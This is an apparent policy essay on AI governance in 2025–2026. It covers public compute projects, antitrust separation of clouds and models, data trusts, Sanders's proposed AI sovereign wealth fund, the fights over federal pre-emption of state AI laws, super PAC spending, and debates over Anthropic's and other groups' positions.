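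California's community colleges have a more modest plan, asking the state for $21 million to develop their own AI network, which they say would cost a "fraction" of commercial services (inewsource, *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, 2026). The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum of $10 per user per month. At that price, $21 million would cover 175,000 people for a year, under a tenth of the colleges' roughly 2 million students. The colleges' claim is plausible if the network can serve most of the students, though those who write long programs with agents would soon use up its capacity.

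The European Union is spending much more. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, supports 19 "AI Factories". AlgeriaTech reports that EuroHPC has relied heavily on academic peer review to allocate computing time. A draft of the gigafactory regulation, published by the Austrian Parliament, described facilities with up to 25,000 advanced processors as capable of developing only "middle-range" models. Alder's larger model would take about four and a half months to train on 25,000 H100s.

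According to the draft, the next generation of frontier models was expected to need at least three to four times as many processors as the most powerful AI Factories have. The planned gigafactories are meant to provide that scale. The EU now wants seven of them instead of five (W.Media, *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*). Up to €10 billion would come from public funds and at least €20 billion from private investors (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). Private-sector consortia would build and run the sites, and EuroHPC and some member states would buy computing time on them (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Public bodies would decide who used the time they had bought, while the operators could sell much of the rest. Bidding closed in November 2026, so the programme has no results yet.

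Switzerland has the most complete example of public ownership. Its national supercomputing centre owns Alps, a machine that cost about 100 million Swiss francs and has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the centre to train the open-weight model Apertus on it. Researchers there decide which projects get time on Alps. Apertus is far behind the best open-weight models, but no company can withdraw it. Swisscom, a majority state-owned telephone company, offers it to businesses.

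### Separating clouds, chips and models

Anti-monopoly scholars would restructure the private AI industry. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that a company that sells an essential input and also competes with its customers has a reason to favour itself. Conduct rules can forbid a cloud company from giving its own model the newest chips first, but a regulator has to catch violations. Structural separation removes the motive by barring one company from owning both businesses. Congress did something similar in 1906, when it stopped railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves.

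The rule would have to cover contracts as well as ownership, since Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI without owning it outright.

Integration can also lower prices by avoiding what economists call double marginalisation, in which two monopolists in a supply chain each add their own margin. Suppose customers buy 100 − *P* units of an AI service at a price of *P* dollars, and the computing for each unit costs $20. A monopolist that owned both the cloud and the model would make the most profit by charging $60 and selling 40 units. If separate monopolists owned them, the cloud company would charge the model company $60 per unit, and the model company would charge customers $80 and sell only 20 units.

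The extra margin disappears if model companies compete. They would then charge about $60, the price they paid for computing. Customers would pay about the same as under the integrated monopolist, because the cloud company would still have its monopoly. Since open models trail closed ones by only a few months, separation would probably do less harm in AI than the two-monopolist case implies. But it would lose some engineering gains. Google designs its chips and models together, and two separate companies would find it harder to share their secret plans.

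If regulators split Google's model business from its data centres, DeepMind would rent its compute, as OpenAI does. Google's data-centre company would still own about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Spreading that ownership would require dividing the data centres among more companies. If each of the five hyperscalers became three companies, the 15 successors would own just under 5% each on average. They would compete for customers, but each would have less bargaining power with Nvidia and less reason to design its own chips.

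### Who could bargain for data?

A data trust gives trustees a legal duty to manage data for the people who contributed it. In a data cooperative, the contributors are members and vote on the rules. Either can refuse a buyer or negotiate a price that no individual could get.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, works much like a data trust. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases, and about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. It holds the data as a guardian for the community, and under its licence outsiders may use the data only in ways that benefit Māori.

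This gives a small community control over data that large companies would find hard to replace. It doesn't protect what is already online. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model, released in 2022, on web audio that included more than 1,300 hours labelled as Māori. A trust therefore has most bargaining power when its members hold rare, unpublished data, such as medical records or recordings of a language that has few of them. It has little when a developer can use something similar from the public web. Controlling data also doesn't provide computing hardware, and Te Hiku used Nvidia's chips.

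### Income with or without control

A government can take a share of AI companies' profits without running them. In 2025, the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. The same year, it took a "golden share" in US Steel, which let it veto some decisions but gave it no claim on the profits.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants public ownership to bring both income and control. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would use voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public and push for ones that help. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress,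 and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to split the two, so that the public received a stake in the AI part. That split could still leave chips, cloud services and models together in one company.

The fund would start with about $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would cost $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay the same amount to their other shareholders. The total of $700 billion is nearly what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026, so the payments could considerably slow the construction of data centres. Sanders might accept this, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. The fund could instead sell 5% of its shares each year, but it would lose half its stake in about 14 years.

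The tax would apply once a company reached $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Newsday. A start-up with sales of $190 million would have a strong reason to stop growing or move abroad, and its investors would expect to lose half their stake if it crossed the threshold. A rate that rose gradually with size would do less damage to the companies most likely to challenge the leaders.

President Trump has also proposed public stakes in AI companies, but Fortune (2026) reports that the White House has not said how large they would be or how it would use them. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes one version in which OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund. A voluntary gift is a much weaker check on a company than a compulsory stake. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic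 may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

A country can collect income from companies without seeking to control them, as Norway does through its sovereign wealth fund. The fund invests only abroad and may hold no more than 10% of a company's voting shares. At the end of 2024 it owned more than 1% of Nvidia. Norwegians gained as Nvidia's value rose, but Nvidia still chose its customers.

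### Why public compute and open weights need each other

Lovén argues that these remedies can fail when governments adopt them separately. If anyone may inspect a model but only a few companies own enough chips to run it, those companies still decide who can check it. If a public cluster offers access to closed models, the cluster's operator controls who gets that access.

Suppose a hospital runs Kimi K3 on a public cluster, and a new government cuts the hospital's computing time. The hospital can move the same weights and its own adaptations to a rented server. If the cluster had offered a closed model under a special licence, the hospital would lose the model too. Public compute limits the power of private clouds, and running open models on it also limits the power of the public operator.

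Lovén goes further and claims that adopting only some of the remedies can be worse than adopting none, because powerful companies adapt to the ones in place. This is possible, but the evidence so far doesn't support it as a general rule. K3 and NAIRR were both incomplete, yet their users were better off than they would have been without them. K3 gave customers a choice of hosts without any public cluster, and NAIRR has helped hundreds of research teams while relying partly on companies with closed models.

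His practical advice is stronger. A government can make publishing the weights a contractual condition of using public computing, for example by giving a laboratory three months on a public cluster only if it releases the weights of the model it trains there. Apertus already combines public computing with published weights. The condition would need an exception for models that fail safety tests.

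Public operators would also have to ration computing time, both among researchers training new models and among ordinary users of popular existing ones. Lovén describes AI infrastructure as rival in production but non-rival in inference, meaning that one person's use of a finished model leaves no less for others. That is true of the weights, which anyone can copy, but each request uses chip capacity that is then unavailable to other users.

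### Political misuse, waste and state monopoly

Many liberals would object that public ownership makes the government an owner of the companies it regulates. If a safety delay cut the companies' value by a tenth, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and a 5% payout would fall by about $100 per person. Politicians might then press regulators to approve a risky model. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the plan would give the government major control and a reason never to let the companies fail. A president could also try to fill the commission with allies and use its votes against critics.

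Supporters can reply that private shareholders have the same financial interest in a hasty release and owe the public no explanation. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Long, staggered terms and published voting records would make the commission harder to capture. Non-voting shares would be safer still, but they would not provide the control that Sanders wants.

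Nationalists worry more about waste and lost time. The European Commission announced its gigafactory plans in April 2025 and expects to choose the winners by early 2027. A private company can order chips much faster. Critics of the Sanders bill also expect it to put American companies at a disadvantage and drive work overseas, according to The Center Square. Supporters of public compute can best reply that it doesn't have to be the fastest or most advanced to be useful. A university studying crop diseases can do good work on last year's chips, and a government can rent capacity while it builds. This reply is a weaker defence of the Sanders bill, because his tax would fall on the companies that nationalists are counting on.

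Libertarians fear a state monopoly, in which officials decide whose research runs and can read what users ask. Public compute is currently far too small to be a monopoly. The 5,000 H100s attributed to the federal resource are about 0.025% of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Several independent operators, and open weights that users can take elsewhere, would further guard against a monopoly.

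The objection is much more serious for a fund that owns half of every large American AI company. If OpenAI cut its prices and took customers from Anthropic, the fund would gain on one holding and lose on the other, so its commission might prefer that neither company cut prices. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that ticket prices had risen by 3–7% because the same investors owned shares in competing US airlines. Other economists dispute that result, but the airlines' investors held far smaller stakes than Sanders's fund would.

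## Why do parties and companies mix the programmes?

None of the three programmes has enough support to pass laws on its own, so politicians often look for measures that people can back for different reasons. Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, for example, have both proposed public stakes in AI companies, though they agree on little else.

Pre-emption, where federal law overrides state AI laws, is one such measure, and its opponents are as varied as its supporters. A libertarian might support it because there would be fewer rules. A nationalist might worry that 50 sets of rules would slow the country down, and a liberal might accept pre-emption in return for a strong federal law.

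### The Senate vote of July 2025

In 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. It was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the Senate, where the moratorium became a condition for federal broadband money. An early version involved $500 million in new funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said later wording put $42 billion at risk. A state might give up its average share of the early funding, $10 million, to keep its AI laws, but few would give up the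 $840 million average implied by Cantwell's figure.

Opponents of the moratorium on state AI regulation included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Dissenting Republican senators argued that the moratorium would endanger jobs, infringe states' rights and let deepfakes spread, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

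Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. She then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Even Cruz voted for removal, so not all 99 senators opposed pre-emption in principle.

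### Pre-emption by executive order

By November, Republicans in Congress were promoting new pre-emption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump then acted without them, issuing an executive order on 11 December. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), justified pre-emption by describing a "race with adversaries for supremacy". It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose access to some broadband money. Agencies also had to consider withholding other grants from states that enforced such laws.

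The order itself doesn't override any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* (2026) points out. The order asked Trump's advisers to draft legislation that would override state laws, but told them to spare those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. The child safety exception answered one of Blackburn's main objections. None of the exceptions limited what the task force could challenge.

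Trump also argued that a patchwork of laws is particularly hard on start-ups. That is a reasonable complaint about laws like Colorado's, which regulated AI used for decisions such as hiring, but it applies poorly to the frontier safety laws in California and New York, which exempt most start-ups from their heaviest duties.

Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original Act when he signed it.

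In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's when the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission lacked that power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that after a year of such efforts, the administration still had no statute to rely on.

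### From a ceiling to a floor

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that combined pre-emption with federal safety rules. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and required large developers to publish safety frameworks and pass audits twice a year. NetChoice, a technology industry group, liked the general approach but called the audits "aggressive". Safety groups liked some of the rules but opposed the pre-emption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said the draft would turn a floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

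The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York's law will give them 72 hours. If the federal rule were a ceiling, Alder, the hypothetical developer, would have 15 days everywhere. If it were a floor, Alder would still have to meet New York's deadline, and states with no rule would gain the federal one. A floor is harder to apply when laws differ in kind. For example, if a state demanded faster reports but counted fewer events as incidents, someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective.

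The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have stopped states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the November elections, Trahan rewrote FRONTIER so that stronger state laws would stay in force.

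By 4 December, none of the three bills, FRONTIER and its main rivals MONITOR and SAFE, would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Obernolte had not formally joined the rewritten FRONTIER Act, so the change may have lost the bill its main Republican supporter.

| Group | Position on pre-emption | How it mixes the programmes |
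|---|---|---|
| Technology investors, such as Marc Andreessen | For | Light rules and open models, in the service of American dominance |
| The Trump White House | For, with exceptions | Light rules, with federal control over exports of chips and sometimes models |
| Populist conservatives, such as Marsha Blackburn | Against the 2025 moratorium | Liberal protections for children and consumers, and states' rights |
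| State governments | Many against the moratorium, in both parties | Safety duties in California, a right to compute in Montana |
| Safety groups, such as ARI | Against | Mostly liberal regulation, at both state and federal level |
| OpenAI | Its president funds a campaign for it | Support for licensing in 2023 and for open weights in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Backed state laws, then drafted a bill to override some of them | Liberal testing rules and nationalist chip controls |

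The White House's position makes more sense as a view about who should decide than as a view about regulation. The administration attacked state safety laws and also took two Anthropic models offline, which looks contradictory as regulatory policy, but both actions move power from states and companies to federal officials. Vice President JD Vance said in September that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), an approach that also leaves the terms to the White House.

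None of these groups made the ownership of compute the issue. They were arguing about which government should write the rules for its owners.

### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, took the dispute into the 2026 campaign. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, so donors can support a position on AI without choosing a party.

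AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an opponent but did not gain an obvious ally.

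Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted slightly less spending on Bores: $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources thought the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

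*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the elections, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Republicans did badly across the country, so these losses don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking the money. The ballot measures are better evidence, because voters decided directly on AI infrastructure and rejected data centres in 40 of 41 cases. Such votes can block new data centres but can't change who owns the existing ones.

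### What does winning the race mean?

Republicans who want to win an AI race still disagree about what winning would be. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, distinguishes four kinds of victory:

- **Military:** the government takes over frontier development and uses it to gain decisive superiority.
- **Diplomatic:** private companies develop the technology, and the government uses access to it to win concessions from other countries.
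- **Economic:** American companies export as much as they can, with few restrictions.
- **Cultural:** American models become so cheap and widespread that most of the world runs on them and absorbs American values.

The cultural version, which Leicht associates with Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg, favours open weights. The military and diplomatic versions require the United States to keep its best technology scarce. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals. If it publishes its model's weights, companies in Brazil and India may choose the model over Kimi K3, but laboratories in Beijing can download it the same day. Keeping the model closed protects the lead but leaves many of those customers to Kimi.

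Leicht thinks a government could combine some of these aims by selling the best models at high prices and giving away slightly weaker ones. The gap would have to be small, because an American model released a year late would be behind the best Chinese open models.

Conservatives also disagree about jobs and about the technology companies. Leicht expects many politicians to side with workers whose jobs are threatened, because these workers have more votes than supporters of strategic technology policy. Many conservatives distrust large technology companies, but frontier AI needs so much capital that small firms are unlikely to replace them. The likely alternative to leaving these companies in charge is a larger federal government, which many conservatives also distrust.

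### Anthropic's combination

Anthropic combines liberal and nationalist positions. It has backed state AI laws and proposed a federal regulator, modelled on the one for aviation, to screen advanced models before release. It also takes the nationalist position that advanced chips should be kept from China, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated in his statement on open weights.

Mandatory tests and chip controls can support each other. If tests delay each American model by two months, the United States would stay ahead of China with a six-month lead but fall behind with a one-month lead. Someone who wants tests therefore has a reason to support chip controls, which might lengthen the lead. The argument fails if the controls do little to slow China, or if American companies use the extra time to develop models faster rather than to test them.

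Both policies could also help Anthropic's business by holding back open models that compete with Claude on price.

### Is "Pacing the Frontier" incoherent?

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's and those of OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The signatories feared that AI would automate its own development faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Governments could build these tools for slowing development without yet agreeing to use them.

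The effort has to be international because a laboratory that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals, and a country that did so might lose its lead.

Milton Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project, points out that this would require cooperation with China, which Anthropic wants to cut off from advanced chips. He finds it "hard to imagine a more incoherent policy stance".

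One reply is that rivals have often cooperated on shared dangers while withholding technology from each other. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. In those years, the American and Soviet governments also worked together to eradicate smallpox and signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons. In 1987 they agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, while American politicians were trying to punish the Japanese company Toshiba because its subsidiary had sold the Soviets advanced machine tools.

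The precedent shows that the two policies are compatible, but pacing AI would be harder than limiting missiles. Inspectors could count missiles, whereas a laboratory could hide a faster training method in a few files. The policies would also interfere with each other more than their Cold War counterparts did, because both depend on chips. Beijing would probably demand looser controls before it let anyone monitor its data centres. Washington could agree, but it would have to give up some of the lead that the controls protect. People who support both policies need to say which they would put first.

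### Telling interest from argument

A company can sincerely hold a position that is also profitable, so the profit is weak evidence about its motives. Its behaviour when principle and profit conflict is better evidence. Meta, for example, retreated from open release as its spending on AI rose, which suggests that commercial interest mattered a great deal.

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. This is good evidence that the company will give up some business for a principle, but the principle had little to do with testing rules or chip controls.

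The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October is evidence on the other side. It would have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Hashim reports that it would have let outside evaluators certify themselves. It would also have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Hashim thinks business interests won out over safety. But Anthropic had recently gone through the June export ban, which gave it a reason to want judges to check federal officials. The ban explains the court requirement much better than the self-certification of evaluators or the override of state laws.

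Another check is whether people with nothing to sell hold the same view. American Compass, a think tank, wants tighter chip controls, and EPIC and ARI defend state AI laws. None of them develops models, so there are arguments for each half of Anthropic's combination that don't depend on the company's revenue. Pre-emption also has supporters with nothing to sell, including libertarian scholars such as Adam Thierer. But companies and investors can fund some arguments far more than others, as the $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz shows.

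After criticism of the leaked draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. If the new version lets states keep stricter rules for frontier developers, Anthropic will have accepted a direct burden on its own business.
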